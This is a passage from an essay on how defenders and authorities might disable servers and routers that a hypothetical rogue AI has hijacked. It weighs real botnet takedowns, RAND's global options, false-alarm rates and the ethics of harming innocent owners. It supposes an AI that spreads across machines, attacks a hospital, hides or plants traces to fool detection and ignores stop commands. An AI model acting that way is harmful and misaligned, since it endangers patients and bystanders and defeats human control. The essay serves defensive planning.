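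The engineer can get some clues from the hardware and traffic. A server with too little memory for a capable model probably runs a program that receives instructions from elsewhere, and regular exchanges with a company that sells access to models would also suggest this. A small dental supplier has little reason to rent a machine full of AI chips. The engineer should therefore find out what "part of the AI" means for this server before she decides that it must be disabled.

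### Blocking traffic at the internet provider

An internet provider can refuse to carry some or all of a machine's traffic. Denning and Strawser note that victims of flooding attacks often ask providers further up the line to drop traffic from the attacking addresses. A provider could block only what the dental firm's server sends to the hospital, which would not harm the firm unless the hospital is also a customer. The provider can remove the filter as quickly as it installed it.

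A broader block does more harm than it may seem. Many households make telephone calls through their router, so cutting off a hijacked router could stop someone from calling an ambulance. Several websites can also share one IP address, and blocking that address takes all of them offline. The provider should begin with the narrowest filter that might work, even if it expects to need a wider one later.

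Blocking fails if the AI can attack from another machine or make its traffic look like ordinary web browsing. It also doesn't prevent harm on the machine itself, such as the AI scrambling the firm's records.

Even a successful block is temporary. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes containment, which halts an incident, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. He warns that lifting containment before neutralisation puts everyone back where they started, and that a contained AI may leave dormant copies on scattered devices. His measures against a hostile AI escalate from targeted isolation, to shutting down networks and denying it computing power, to shutting down critical infrastructure. Starting with the least drastic measure helps the dental firm because someone may reach its director, or the host, while the block holds.

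### Stop commands

After seizing Coreflood's servers, the authorities installed substitutes. Whenever an infected computer in the United States contacted one, the substitute replied with a stop command already built into the malware. The malware started again each time the computer restarted, as Denning and Strawser explain, but it then contacted the substitute server and received the same command.

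The command used Coreflood's own controls and left the owner's files alone. The Justice Department promised that officials would never access information stored on the computers, and said that owners it identified would learn how to opt out. A company might have opted out because it wanted to study the malware or did not trust a stranger's command on its computers.

The operation gave owners and antivirus companies time. Coreflood's operators could no longer send out the new versions they had regularly released to stay ahead of antivirus programs. The Justice Department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* (2011) describes a hospital network where 2,000 of 14,000 computers were infected. Because the malware had stopped running, the staff could concentrate on investigation and repair instead of rushing to prevent further losses.

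Officials also reported that the botnet had shrunk by nearly 90 percent in the United States. eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Reprogram Botnet to Remove Coreflood Permanently* gives the underlying figures, a fall from about 800,000 requests on April 13 to fewer than 100,000 on April 22. It notes that an infected computer sent a request every time it restarted, which might be several times a day. The figures are therefore evidence of a large decline, but not an exact count of cleaned machines. They also can't isolate the effect of the stop command, because the FBI was warning owners through their internet providers over the same period. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle*, an FBI agent later put the reduction at more than 95 percent and credited the warnings, providers and antivirus companies as well as the substitute server.

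The FBI treated permanent removal differently from the temporary stop. Krebs on Security (2011) reports that the FBI sent about 19,000 commands to uninstall Coreflood, all to computers belonging to some two dozen victims who had agreed in writing. None of them reported ill effects. That is encouraging, although organisations willing to sign a form may have had better technical staff than the average owner. The FBI couldn't identify or reach all the other owners. When it prepared to switch off the substitute server, it acknowledged that Coreflood would start running again on computers that still had it, but the criminals would have no access because the domains remained under seizure.

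This sequence is a good model for dealing with innocent owners. The authorities acted temporarily on everyone's machines and made permanent changes only for owners who agreed. It worked because Coreflood accepted commands from whoever controlled its servers. A simple program left behind by a rogue AI might also accept forged commands, if defenders can work out their format. There is no comparable way to stop an AI running on the machine itself, unless its developer built one that still works.

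An AI agent takes instructions in ordinary language, so someone could try sending it a message telling it to stop. The agent might ignore the message or treat it as an attack. Testing the message on another copy of the model would only partly help, because an agent's behaviour also depends on what it has read and done so far.

### Deleting files and changing settings

On April 13, 2021, the FBI sent a command through each of the remaining Exchange web shells. According to Hunton, the command was designed to make the server delete only the shell. The FBI neither informed the owners beforehand nor asked their permission, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers*.

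Deleting the shells didn't make the servers safe. The Justice Department warned that owners might still have to patch the Exchange software and expel the hackers from their networks. An intruder who had already created a second way in could use it the next day, and a rogue AI might use it within seconds of noticing the first deletion.

The police operation against Qakbot, another botnet, intruded more on the owners' machines. According to the Justice Department, the FBI redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers, which instructed infected computers to download an uninstaller written by law enforcement. This method can remove malware that has no uninstall command, but it runs a new program on computers whose owners didn't choose it. The FBI had identified more than 700,000 infected computers, so a flaw in the program could have caused damage on far more machines than one engineer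 could reach by hand.

In June 2026, police in several countries cleaned websites that spread SocGholish, malware that visitors installed because it looked like a browser update. According to the Dutch police's *International law enforcement initiate hunt on malware group SocGholish*, the operation covered 14,971 websites built with WordPress, a publishing program. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that some belonged to restaurants and vehicle repair shops. Like the dental firm, such businesses are unlikely to have a security specialist on duty. Dutch police fixed weaknesses in the sites and notified the owners.

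Owners still had to change their passwords and delete accounts they didn't recognise. This division of labour is sensible because an outsider can recognise known malware but may not be able to tell a hacker's account from that of a new waiter who updates the menu. The dental firm's staff likewise know which files are theirs. If they can't be reached, the engineer should delete only what she can confidently identify.

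The planners of the Gootloader operation in November 2026 also had to choose which machines to enter. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, many of them through hijacked websites. According to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), the authorities cleaned more than 100 servers, including hijacked websites, and seized US domains that delivered and controlled the malware. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks malware, worked with internet providers to find other infected systems and help notify their owners. By cleaning the servers that infected others, the authorities could protect many people while entering relatively few machines.

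All these deletions depended on knowing what to look for. A rogue AI may write a different program for each machine, so a command that works on one server could miss the AI on another. Its model is harder to hide because it is large, although the AI could split it into pieces or disguise it. If the copies among the dental firm's files are only small programs that download the model again, blocking the download might keep the AI from restarting while someone deletes the programs.

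Sometimes the intruder's most important change is to a setting. In April 2026, the Justice Department announced Operation Masquerade, against a Russian military intelligence unit that had changed the DNS settings on TP-Link routers in American homes and small businesses. As a result, some people who tried to reach services such as Microsoft's webmail could arrive at an imitation, where the unit could steal their passwords. The FBI sent the routers commands that collected evidence, switched them back to the internet provider's DNS servers and blocked the unit's way in.

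The table lists changing settings after deleting malware because the settings belong to the owner and the malware to the intruder. In practice, changing a setting can do less harm than deletion. Replacing a DNS setting that Russian officers had chosen did the household no harm, but closing all remote access to a router could lock out a son who looks after his parents' connection from another city.

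### Making an act reversible and telling the owner

To reduce the risk of mistakes in Operation Masquerade, the FBI tested its commands extensively on the affected TP-Link hardware and firmware, the built-in software that runs a router. The Justice Department says the commands didn't disrupt the routers' normal operation or collect the content of users' communications. The FBI worked with internet providers to notify owners, who could undo the changes at any time by pressing the factory reset button or logging in to the router's settings page.

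This kind of testing is possible when many machines run the same software. A team can buy one router of each affected model, infect it and see what a command does. The dental firm's server has its own mix of programs and files, so the engineer would learn less from a successful test on another server. She could test on a copy of the firm's disk instead, but making one takes time and exposes the firm's records to her.

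The reset button is useful because a household can press it without technical knowledge or anyone's permission, while an AI elsewhere on the internet can't. The settings page lacks this advantage because an AI with the password can log in and reverse the repair. But a factory reset may also restore the original password and the weakness that let the intruder in. The department therefore urged owners to update the router's firmware, and to replace the router if its manufacturer no longer supported it.

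Owners can undo a change only if they know about it. If the change stops a printer from working, notice also saves people from looking for the wrong fault. The notice should identify the machine, describe what changed and when, and explain how to reverse it. It should also give a way to check that the message is genuine, because criminals would send fake police notices to get people to click a link.

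When a rogue AI has hijacked the machines, some of this notice may have to come after the action. Warning 15,000 website owners in advance would probably alert the AI too, and it could move before anyone acted. A letter or call from the internet provider the next day would still let the owner check the result. A temporary method can stay in place until the owner has had a chance to respond.

Coreflood's opt-out is harder to copy here. The malware mainly stole from the people whose computers it infected, so an owner who refused help mostly risked their own money. The AI on the dental firm's server is attacking hospital patients, so the firm can't be the one to decide whether the attack continues. It could reasonably choose how the attack is stopped, for example by shutting the server down itself if it can do so quickly enough.

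The surest way to make deletion or wiping reversible is to copy the disk first. The hosting company should keep the copy rather than the engineer, because it already stores the firm's data under contract. The copy will also contain the AI, so it has to stay disconnected until someone can extract the invoices without starting anything else. Even a complete copy restores only the records, and the firm may still have lost a customer by missing a large order while the server was down.

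### Wiping and destroying

None of the police operations described here wiped an owner's whole machine, though the machines ranged from household routers to company email servers. This suggests that having too many machines to inspect by hand isn't enough reason to wipe them. Wiping may still be necessary in other cases, because these operations dealt with ordinary malware, which usually has known files or controls that defenders can attack separately.

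Wiping is most justified when nobody can find all the AI's copies, as on the dental firm's server. But a wipe still fails if the firm restores a backup that already contains the AI, or if the intruder can return through the same weak password. The records in a nine-day-old backup are useful only if the AI arrived after the backup was made, or if someone can separate them from the backup's programs.

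On a rented virtual server, the host can often avoid a wipe by disconnecting the old disk and starting a clean server with an empty one. The firm is offline for about as long as after a wipe, but its records still exist, and specialists can search them for the AI over the following weeks. The engineer, who can enter the server but can't attach a spare disk through the host's equipment, may have only the destructive option. In that case the wipe is necessary partly because the engineer is doing the job instead of the host.

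Destroying the hardware adds little if someone can unplug the machine. It makes sense only when nobody can reach the power or the network connection, or when the AI could restore power before anyone arrived. Even then, it harms every customer who uses the machine and doesn't affect copies kept elsewhere.

### Measures that would reach everyone's machines

If a rogue AI had spread across the world, someone might consider disabling hardware on a much larger scale. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three global options for countering an AI that threatens humanity or the US government. He chose measures that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. He did not assess local measures, such as disconnecting part of a network, so his doubts about the global options don't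 apply to them.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating electromagnetic pulses that would produce damaging voltages in wires and electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Everyone in those areas could lose equipment, whether or not the AI had ever used it.

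The pulse might also harm bystanders more reliably than the AI. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Power lines are vulnerable because long wires collect more of the energy. The AI could therefore survive in a data centre with its own power while nearby households lost electricity. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

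Vermeer's second option is to shut down the internet, which would leave most hardware intact but cut off hospitals, banks and everyone else who depends on a connection. One way to do this is to disable the 13 root servers at the top of the DNS. Twelve organisations run them, nine of them based in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored answers expired. People would then struggle to reach websites by name, but an AI could keep using numerical addresses.

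Interfering with the routes between large networks would require control of companies in many countries. Cutting the physical connections would require disabling more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as undersea cables, satellites and private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it, and without the internet it would be hard to tell owners what to look for.

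The remaining option is to release specialised AI tools. Vermeer describes "digital vermin" that would spread between machines and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Releasing them would mean deliberately putting a second intruder on innocent owners' machines. Vermeer would ideally include an off switch, but he treats it as optional because the rogue AI might discover it and recovery might have to wait.

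Vermeer also considers a "hunter/killer AI" that would enter infected systems and remove the rogue AI. This resembles the FBI's deletion of web shells, but the tool would have to adapt as the rogue AI fought back, so nobody could test every action in advance. He worries that a tool independent enough to win might itself escape human control. He thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options but calls them highly speculative.

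He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. If the authorities can identify particular targets, he suggests they might cut power to a group of data centres, or to a region, instead of using a pulse. Cutting power to a data centre would still take thousands of uninvolved customers offline, and some would lose unsaved data. But most of their disks would survive, and the operator could turn the power back on.

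## Estimating error and side effects before acting

Even a minimally intrusive method can harm people needlessly. The engineer may have traced the attack to the wrong server, or the dental firm may share its machine with a pharmacy she doesn't know about. The AI may return on Monday through the same weak password. The engineer may also erase the only record of where the AI went next. The table shows how people usually discover each kind of error and what could have caught it in time.

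| Error | What reveals it | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had hijacked the machine | The attack continues unchanged, or the owner can explain the suspicious activity | A second test based on different evidence |
| Other people depend on the machine | Complaints from people the planners didn't know about | Asking the host or service provider who uses it |
| The operation overloads a network | Traffic or failed requests rise as soon as it starts | A trial on a few machines, with a speed limit |
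| The AI returns through the same weakness | The same activity reappears hours or days later | Finding out how the AI got in, and closing that route |
| The act destroys evidence or data | Nobody can tell what the machine was doing, or the owner's files are missing | Copying the memory and disk first, and testing the copy |

### False alarms

In a hypothetical example, investigators scan one million machines for a rogue AI that has hijacked 1,000 of them. Their test flags 99 percent of the hijacked machines and wrongly flags 1 percent of the clean ones. That makes 990 hijacked machines and 9,990 clean ones, or 10,980 in all, so only about 9 percent of the flagged machines are hijacked. If each wipe costs the owner $500, wiping them all costs $5.49 million, of which $4.995 million falls on owners whose machines were clean.

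The test isn't bad. There are simply 999 clean machines for every hijacked one, so 1 percent of the clean machines is a much larger number than 99 percent of the hijacked ones. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

odds after the test = odds before × (share of hijacked machines flagged ÷ share of clean machines flagged)

The odds before the test are 1 to 999. The test multiplies them by 99, which gives 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10.

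The engineer starts from better odds because she traced an attack to a particular server. If tracing alone gave a 50% chance that the AI was there, the same test would raise it to 99%. But tracing can also fail, because several customers may share an internet address or the host may have reassigned it since the attack.

Investigators could run a second test, with the same error rates, on the 10,980 flagged machines. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first test, it flags about 980 of the hijacked machines and 100 of the clean ones. The hijacked share rises to about 91 percent, and the cost to owners of clean machines falls to about $50,000. However, the two tests together miss about 20 hijacked machines, compared with 10 for a single test.

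A second test helps only if it is independent of the first. Suppose the first test looks for heavy traffic to a company that sells access to AI models. A furniture shop with a chatbot on its website will produce such traffic every day, so the investigators learn nothing by repeating the test. The same chatbot can also trigger a different test, such as one that looks for its access key on the disk. If half of the wrongly flagged machines have something on them that triggers both tests, the hijacked share of the machines flagged by both rises only to 16 percent. It would be better to ask the shop whether it uses a chatbot, or to ask the hosting company whether the machine was doing unusual work when the attack began.

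A rogue AI could also make the tests fail by hiding its traces, or by planting them on clean machines so that defenders wipe those instead. Nobody knows the real error rates. Investigators could estimate the false-alarm rate by running a test on a few thousand machines that specialists have already checked. To measure what share of hijacked machines the test catches, they would need machines known to run a rogue AI, and for now they would have to use simulations instead.

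Hijacked machines can do more damage while the investigators wait for another test. In the example, the extra test saves owners of clean machines about $4.95 million, or roughly $5,000 for each of the 990 hijacked machines. If the test takes six hours, waiting is financially worthwhile unless the average hijacked machine does more than $5,000 of damage in that time. A router relaying spam probably won't, but a server attacking a hospital might. The investigators can limit the damage during the wait if internet providers temporarily block the suspicious traffic. The furniture shop then loses its chatbot for six hours but keeps its files.

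Even supporters of hitting back have asked for high certainty. Himma (2007), in *Internet Security*, quotes Tim Mullen's argument that people may neutralise a machine that attacks them, but only if it is "clearly and definitively infected". A flag that is wrong ten times out of eleven falls far short of that standard.

### Customers Microsoft hadn't counted

Seizing a domain usually doesn't harm the owners of hijacked machines, but it can cause serious harm if innocent people use the same domain. No-IP provides dynamic DNS, which gives a home or small office a fixed name on the internet even though its numerical address keeps changing. Criminals used No-IP names to communicate with computers infected by two malware families. *Microsoft takes on global cybercrime epidemic in tenth malware disruption* (Boscovich, 2014) reports that Microsoft had detected this malware more than 7.4 million times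 in a year.

On June 26, 2014, a Nevada court gave Microsoft control of 23 No-IP domains. According to Krebs on Security (2014), Microsoft was supposed to filter out more than 18,400 malicious hostnames (individual names under those domains) and let all other traffic through. But legitimate hostnames stopped working too.

The two companies disagree about the scale of the damage. No-IP's marketing manager told Krebs on Security that four million hostnames were offline, and that only a little over 2,000 of the hostnames on Microsoft's list were still active. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) puts the damage at nearly five million hostnames and 1.8 million customers. Microsoft acknowledged only that "a number of" customers had suffered outages because of a technical error. The digital rights group EFF calls the seizure 99.6 percent overbroad, which roughly matches 18,000 names out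 of five million. Based on No-IP's count of active malicious names, the figure would be 99.96 percent.

Those percentages give every name equal weight, but some names matter far more than others. One person commented under No-IP's account that he used cameras to check on his infirm mother, who lived alone. Another said that customers couldn't reach his small company's phone system for days. Nobody seems to have verified these stories, but they describe ordinary uses of the service that a list of hostnames wouldn't have revealed. EFF quotes Microsoft as telling the court that it would let traffic through to other names, "if there are any such sub-domains at all". Since Microsoft was unsure whether it would affect any innocent customers, it probably hadn't estimated what they would lose.

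No-IP blames the outage on misconfigured servers that couldn't answer its usual billions of queries a day. EFF suspects that Microsoft lacked the capacity, but says the details are unclear to outsiders. Microsoft said on July 1 that it had fixed the fault, but No-IP disputes this. No-IP had all its domains back by July 3, and the last users came back online after nearly a week, according to *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014).

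Microsoft could have taken over one domain first and compared the number of answered queries with No-IP's normal figure. That would have required talking to No-IP, and Microsoft argued that advance notice would let the criminals escape. EFF replied that this justified keeping the plan from the criminals but not from No-IP. The settlement supports EFF, because in it Microsoft conceded that No-IP was not knowingly involved and took immediate corrective action once notified. According to the settlement, Microsoft had found malware that No-IP had missed, so No-IP could not have solved the problem without Microsoft's evidence.

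### A repair that clogged the network

In August 2003 a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. A week later another worm, Welchia, began entering computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Many owners would have wanted this, but nobody had asked them or worked out what would happen when thousands of copies did it at once.

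Each copy of Welchia looked for more computers by sending pings, short messages that check whether a machine is there. Slides from NANOG, a network operators' group, show that the worm targeted its host's block of some 65,000 addresses and three neighbouring blocks. The copies inside one large organisation therefore pinged many of the same addresses repeatedly, while monitors elsewhere on the internet would have missed many of the infections. Vincent Weafer of the security company Symantec says in *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (Naraine, 2003) that the traffic swamped networks and kept administrators from cleaning up Blaster. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* instead attributes the problem to computers downloading the patch at the same moment. The pings and the downloads probably both contributed.

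Welchia badly disrupted the US Navy's network, which had escaped Blaster. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services on 50,000 computers nearly stopped. The Navy's antivirus software recognised Blaster but not Welchia. Staff had spent weeks testing the patch, because earlier patches had caused trouble, and were about to install it. Welchia therefore stopped people from working while providing a repair that the Navy was about to make itself.

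Estimates of the damage vary. Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, cites a report that three quarters of the network was unusable. Route Fifty's figures suggest closer to half, since the network had 96,815 users at the time. Rowe (2003), in *Urgent*, says Welchia effectively stopped all traffic at her university, but she also mentions the effects of a power cut. The security blog Smarter MSP reports that Air Canada had to check in passengers by hand and that the State Department's visa processing was disrupted, though a vendor's retelling is weaker evidence than the Navy's own account.

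In response to Welchia, some administrators considered blocking all pings, but Pearson (2003) relayed reports that this broke a Microsoft directory service that organisations relied on. He recommended blocking only 92-byte pings, the size Welchia used.

A trial in a closed network of a few hundred computers would probably have exposed Welchia's flood of pings, and a limit on how many each copy could send would have reduced it. Operation Masquerade's planners, by contrast, tested their commands on the affected router models first. Welchia's author set the worm to delete itself, according to Smarter MSP, but not until January 1, 2004, more than four months after the damage began. Weaver thought Welchia should end the case for defensive worms. That conclusion may go too far for a slow worm that someone can switch off, but an owner would still have to trust a stranger's estimate of its effects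 on thousands of different networks.

### BrickerBot and reinfection

In late 2016 criminals used Mirai, a botnet of insecure devices, to flood several targets with traffic. Someone calling himself Janit0r responded by destroying such devices before criminals could use them. His program, BrickerBot, overwrote their built-in software. According to the US government alert *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (ICS-CERT, 2017), it got in through hard-coded passwords, which manufacturers build into devices and owners often can't change. Janit0r treated a weak password as sufficient reason to act, so he didn't need to test whether a device had been hijacked. Many owners may have lost a device that nobody would ever have hijacked.

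Silicon UK reports that Janit0r claimed to have disabled about 200,000 devices by January 2017 and more than two million by late April. A security firm said it couldn't verify these claims. By December he claimed ten million. *BrickerBot*, by a researcher at the security company F5, says that F5 had noticed a lull in attacks on such devices and had suggested BrickerBot as one possible cause, but could only speculate without more data. It also calls ten million barely a blip beside the 8.4 billion connected devices forecast for 2017. Comparing the claim with the number of devices that botnets could take over would be more useful, but nobody has a reliable figure for that.

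Even individual outages are hard to attribute. On April 10, 2017, customers of Sierra Tel, a Californian provider, lost their internet connections, and SC Media's *IoT malware turf war takes out innocent ISP provider* reports that they lost phone service too. According to *US ISP goes down as two malware families go to war* (2017), Janit0r said that BrickerBot was active on the network, but that other malware had just infected the same modems and might share the blame. Security Intelligence's *Did an IoT Device War Take Down Sierra Tel?* reports that replacement modems ran out and the last customers didn't get theirs until April 22.

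India's state-owned provider BSNL said that a malware attack in July 2017 had affected nearly 2,000 modems that still had the password "admin" (domain-b, *BSNL asks internet users to change password after malware attack*, 2017). Bose, in *Was It "BrickerBot"?*, puts the total at 60,000 and questions whether BrickerBot was responsible. Loeb (2017) reports that Janit0r claimed the attack. Loeb also cites the Indian newspaper The Hindu, which found that modems were still vulnerable after a reset, even with new passwords.

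If that is correct, customers lost their connections and then got back modems that an intruder could take over again. F5 makes a similar point about owners who replace a destroyed device with one that is just as insecure. Removing an intruder without closing the way it came in usually leads to reinfection. Blaster was still infecting new computers a year after Welchia, despite a removal tool from Microsoft. If the AI returns to the dental firm's server two days after the wipe, the firm has lost nine days of orders and been free of the AI for only two days.

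The engineer can reduce this risk by finding out how the AI got in, or by having the host start a clean copy of the server with new passwords and check whether the old route still works. For an operation against thousands of devices, the planners should also count the devices they would have to replace. In October 2023, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of routers of a US provider destroyed*, about half of Windstream's customers lost their connections within three days. Resetting the routers didn't help, so the company had to replace them. An operation against a rogue AI that disabled routers permanently would also leave households waiting for replacements.

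Janit0r eventually noticed another side effect. SC Magazine's *BrickerBot creators announce retirement from active operations* reports his worry that the public would stop taking researchers' warnings seriously, because they kept warning of dangerous botnets that then seemed to come to nothing. This assumes that he had stopped the botnets, which is as hard to verify as his totals.

### Lost evidence and lost data

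Switching a machine off erases its working memory, which may hold the AI's current instructions, the passwords it is using and the addresses of its other copies. Wiping the disk also removes the logs that could show how the AI got in. Other victims may need this information more than the dental firm does, because it could lead investigators to machines that the AI still controls.

If the hospital's lawyers ask why the firm's server attacked patients, the logs may be the firm's only proof that an intruder was responsible. The engineer may also need them to show that she picked the right machine. Without a copy of the logs, nobody can tell afterwards whether a wiped machine was one of the 990 flagged correctly or one of the 9,990 flagged by mistake, and investigators who wipe every machine they flag may never find out how often they are wrong.

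Pausing a virtual server avoids these losses, but on a physical machine someone should disconnect the network, copy the memory and only then cut the power. Copying the memory may take minutes, while copying a large disk may take hours, so in an emergency the memory should be copied first. The host should separately test the firm's backup by restoring and opening a few invoices before anyone relies on it, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

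### When the hijacked server is in a hospital

Suppose the AI runs on a hospital's server and uses it to steal card numbers from online shops, costing them about $40,000 a night. The same server also passes alarms from thirty patients' heart monitors to the nurses' station. An investigator at a card company sees only an address that sends stolen data. If she has the server shut down, the thefts stop, but a nurse may not learn that a patient's heart has stopped. Even a small chance of a death would outweigh the shops' losses.

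Denning and Strawser generally defend active measures against hijacked computers, but they warn that an action affecting life support could kill someone, and that it may be impermissible if nobody can reasonably estimate its effects. They prefer to disable only the traffic and software involved in an attack. In the Coreflood botnet case, the authorities left the malware in place partly because removing it might have damaged the computers in unforeseen ways.

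The investigator can look up who uses the address and telephone the hospital, which takes calls at night. If the technician on duty says that the server handles alarms, nurses can move to the bedsides before anyone disconnects it. A twenty-minute delay would cost the shops about $1,000 if the thefts are spread over a twelve-hour night. Meanwhile, the hospital's internet provider could block the traffic to the shops without interrupting the alarms.

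Leaving the server alone isn't safe either, because an AI that controls it might silence the alarms, on purpose or by using up the server's memory. So the nurses need to know about the intruder even if the investigator shuts nothing down.

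## Whether necessity justifies harm to an innocent owner

Suppose the engineer has found the right server, nobody at the hosting company answers, and blocking the server's address hasn't helped because the AI sends its traffic through other people's routers. Only wiping the server will protect the hospital's patients, and the dental firm will lose nine days of orders as a result. The engineer still needs a reason why the firm, which did nothing wrong, should bear that loss.

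### Why self-defence isn't enough

In *The Ethics of Tracing Hacker Attacks through the Machines of Innocent Persons*, the philosopher Kenneth Himma (2004) sets out the usual conditions for using force to defend oneself or others. The force must be proportional to the attack, necessary to repel it or prevent its harm, and directed at the people responsible without being likely to harm anyone else. Wiping a hijacked machine seems to fail the last condition, because the loss falls on a firm that isn't responsible for the attack.

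Himma allows one exception, for innocent attackers. If a plainly insane man attacks someone, the victim may fight back although the man isn't to blame. Nobody may use defensive force on an innocent bystander, but Himma thinks hijacked machines seem to count as innocent attackers. Lin (2016), in *Ethics of Hacking Back*, similarly compares them to someone whom criminals have forced to carry out an armed robbery or a suicide bombing. The police may stop this person without first finding out what he intended. Lin adds that the comparison isn't quite right, because a hacker may have left by the time anyone hits back, so there may be less urgency.

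Both comparisons treat the machine and its owner as one. The insane man moves his own arm, but the dental firm's director is asleep while an intruder uses the director's rented computer. If a thief drives a stolen van at a crowd, the police may shoot out the tyres to stop him. The van's owner hasn't attacked anyone, even innocently, so self-defence doesn't explain why she should lose the use of her van.

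The exception is also disputed. Himma cites the philosopher Michael Otsuka, who sees no morally significant difference between innocent attackers and innocent bystanders because neither is responsible for the attack. If Otsuka is right, the firm has a bystander's full protection even if it is classed as an attacker.

Self-defence permits more harm than necessity does. In self-defence, a person may kill one attacker to save one victim. According to Himma, the most common explanation is that the attacker forfeits the right not to be attacked for as long as the attack lasts. A bystander has not forfeited this right, so anyone who harms a bystander must achieve a significantly greater good. If self-defence justified harming the firm, the hospital could perhaps destroy $50,000 worth of the firm's records to prevent $50,000 of damage to its own, but necessity would not permit this.

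### Himma's necessity principle

In Himma's main example, a man is throwing petrol bombs at a house with a child inside. He throws them from the land of a neighbour who is away on business, and the child's mother can stop him only by going onto that land. Nearly everyone would let her. She infringes the neighbour's property right, but the harm to the neighbour is tiny compared with the death of a child. From such cases Himma derives a principle. A person may infringe an innocent person's right if and only if:

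1. doing so is reasonably likely to achieve something of great moral value
2. whatever the right protects is worth significantly less
3. there is no way to achieve the same thing without infringing the right
4. the person who acts is otherwise properly respectful of the owner's rights.

Himma adds that the person who acts must have adequate reason to believe that the conditions hold. If she lacks that reason and no other principle justifies what she does, she wrongs the owner.

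Himma then applies the principle to tracing, in which a victim enters one hijacked machine after another to find out who is behind an attack. Tracing can't count as defence, because it doesn't stop the attack and works only while the attack continues. But it could help bring a criminal to justice, and Himma thinks this benefit far outweighs a brief digital trespass. He also accepts that a victim often has no better method, because the police respond too slowly.

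However, the trace is unlikely to succeed, because careful hackers route their attacks through several layers of hijacked machines, and each layer makes the hackers harder to reach. Himma concludes that private victims usually lack adequate reason to believe that the trespass will achieve the good that was supposed to justify it.

Himma's other objection concerns side effects. Businesses that discover one another in their networks may stop trusting each other. If one of the hijacked machines belongs to North Korean officials, an American company's trace might increase tension between two nuclear-armed governments. Himma admits that the worst case may well not happen. But he argues that a victim can't reasonably believe the benefits outweigh the harm, because she can't reliably estimate how likely the worst case is.

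Himma (2004), in *Targeting the innocent*, extends this reasoning to counterattacks. A victim without special knowledge can't reliably predict the direct or indirect effects of an aggressive response, so she lacks adequate reason to think it will do enough good to outweigh the harm to innocent people.

### From tracing a hacker to removing an AI

Himma wrote about victims of ordinary hackers. His objection that traces fail doesn't apply to the engineer, because she doesn't need to find out who is behind the attack. If the AI runs on the dental firm's server, wiping that server can protect the hospital even if nobody learns where the AI came from.

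A similar problem arises if the AI has spread widely. Suppose it runs on 1,000 machines, and each wipe has an independent 99 percent chance of removing it. The probability of removing it from all 1,000 is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If a single surviving copy can rebuild everything, the wipes will almost certainly fail to end the threat. They might still weaken the AI or gain time, but the operation's planners would then have to justify the owners' losses by that smaller benefit, not by saving the world from the AI.

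There is also more at stake than in a typical trace, where the victim hopes to get someone arrested. A trespass to protect patients' lives is more like the mother's than the tracer's. The engineer can also be less precise about the harm to the firm, because it doesn't matter much whether the firm will lose $20,000 or $60,000 if a patient would otherwise die.

The objection about side effects still applies to wiping, but Himma takes it too far. The child's mother can't estimate the probability that her neighbour will start a feud over the trespass, or that the feud will end in a killing. Some unlikely disaster could follow from almost any rescue. If a rescue were wrong whenever the rescuer couldn't estimate the probability of such a disaster, the necessity principle would permit hardly anything, not even the rescue in the case from which Himma derives it.

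It would be more reasonable to expect the engineer to know only what she could have found out in the time available. She should find out whether other customers share the server, because an hour offline might be serious for one of them. She needn't rule out a diplomatic crisis unless something about the address suggests a government. Himma's exception for special knowledge also helps her, because she has seen the AI's files restart. A host that keeps records of its customers knows much more. Himma also says his argument covers only the tracing technology of his time and only private parties, since a legitimate state may do things that private people may not.

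### Innocent shields

The necessity principle assumes that one person's loss can be weighed against another's gain. Nozick rejects this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that because each person has a separate life, no overall social good can justify sacrificing some people for others. On this view, rights limit what anyone may do, whatever the total benefit. The director could tell the engineer that the patients' gain does nothing for him, and that he is not a resource for the hospital to use.

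Nozick doesn't apply this straightforwardly to people who are in the way of a defence. In one of his examples, someone throws an innocent man down a well at you. If he lands on you, he will survive but you will die. You have a ray gun that could destroy him first. Nozick calls the falling man an "innocent threat" and thinks that different principles must govern what you may do to him. He also describes "innocent shields", such as people an aggressor has strapped to the front of a tank. They threaten nobody, but a defender can't hit the tank without hitting them. Nozick doesn't say whether the defender may fire.

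The dental firm's case includes something like both. The running server is a threat because it is carrying out the attack. The invoices do nothing to the hospital but are mixed in with the AI's copies, so they resemble people strapped to the tank. This is another reason to delete only the AI if possible. When it isn't, the engineer destroys the invoices because they are in the way.

Both of Nozick's examples are easier if defending yourself would destroy only property. If someone throws another man's piano down the well at you, hardly anyone would say you must let it kill you rather than destroy it. The owner would lose something valuable, but not his life. The firm's records matter more to eight people than a piano does to one, because their wages may depend on the records. Still, the comparison suggests that Nozick's cases are hard because someone would die whatever you did.

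Nozick also asks whether an innocent shield may fight back against the defender. Suppose the director wakes up, sees the engineer, a stranger to him, in his server and locks her out. He may reasonably do that until he learns what is happening. Himma thinks a security officer chasing a robber may cross private land even if the owner is at home and refuses, because the trespass is so small. Nine days of orders are a larger loss, so the director may have a stronger objection than the landowner. But once he knows about the hospital, he can't reasonably lock the engineer out and leave the AI running.

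### The hiker and the cabin

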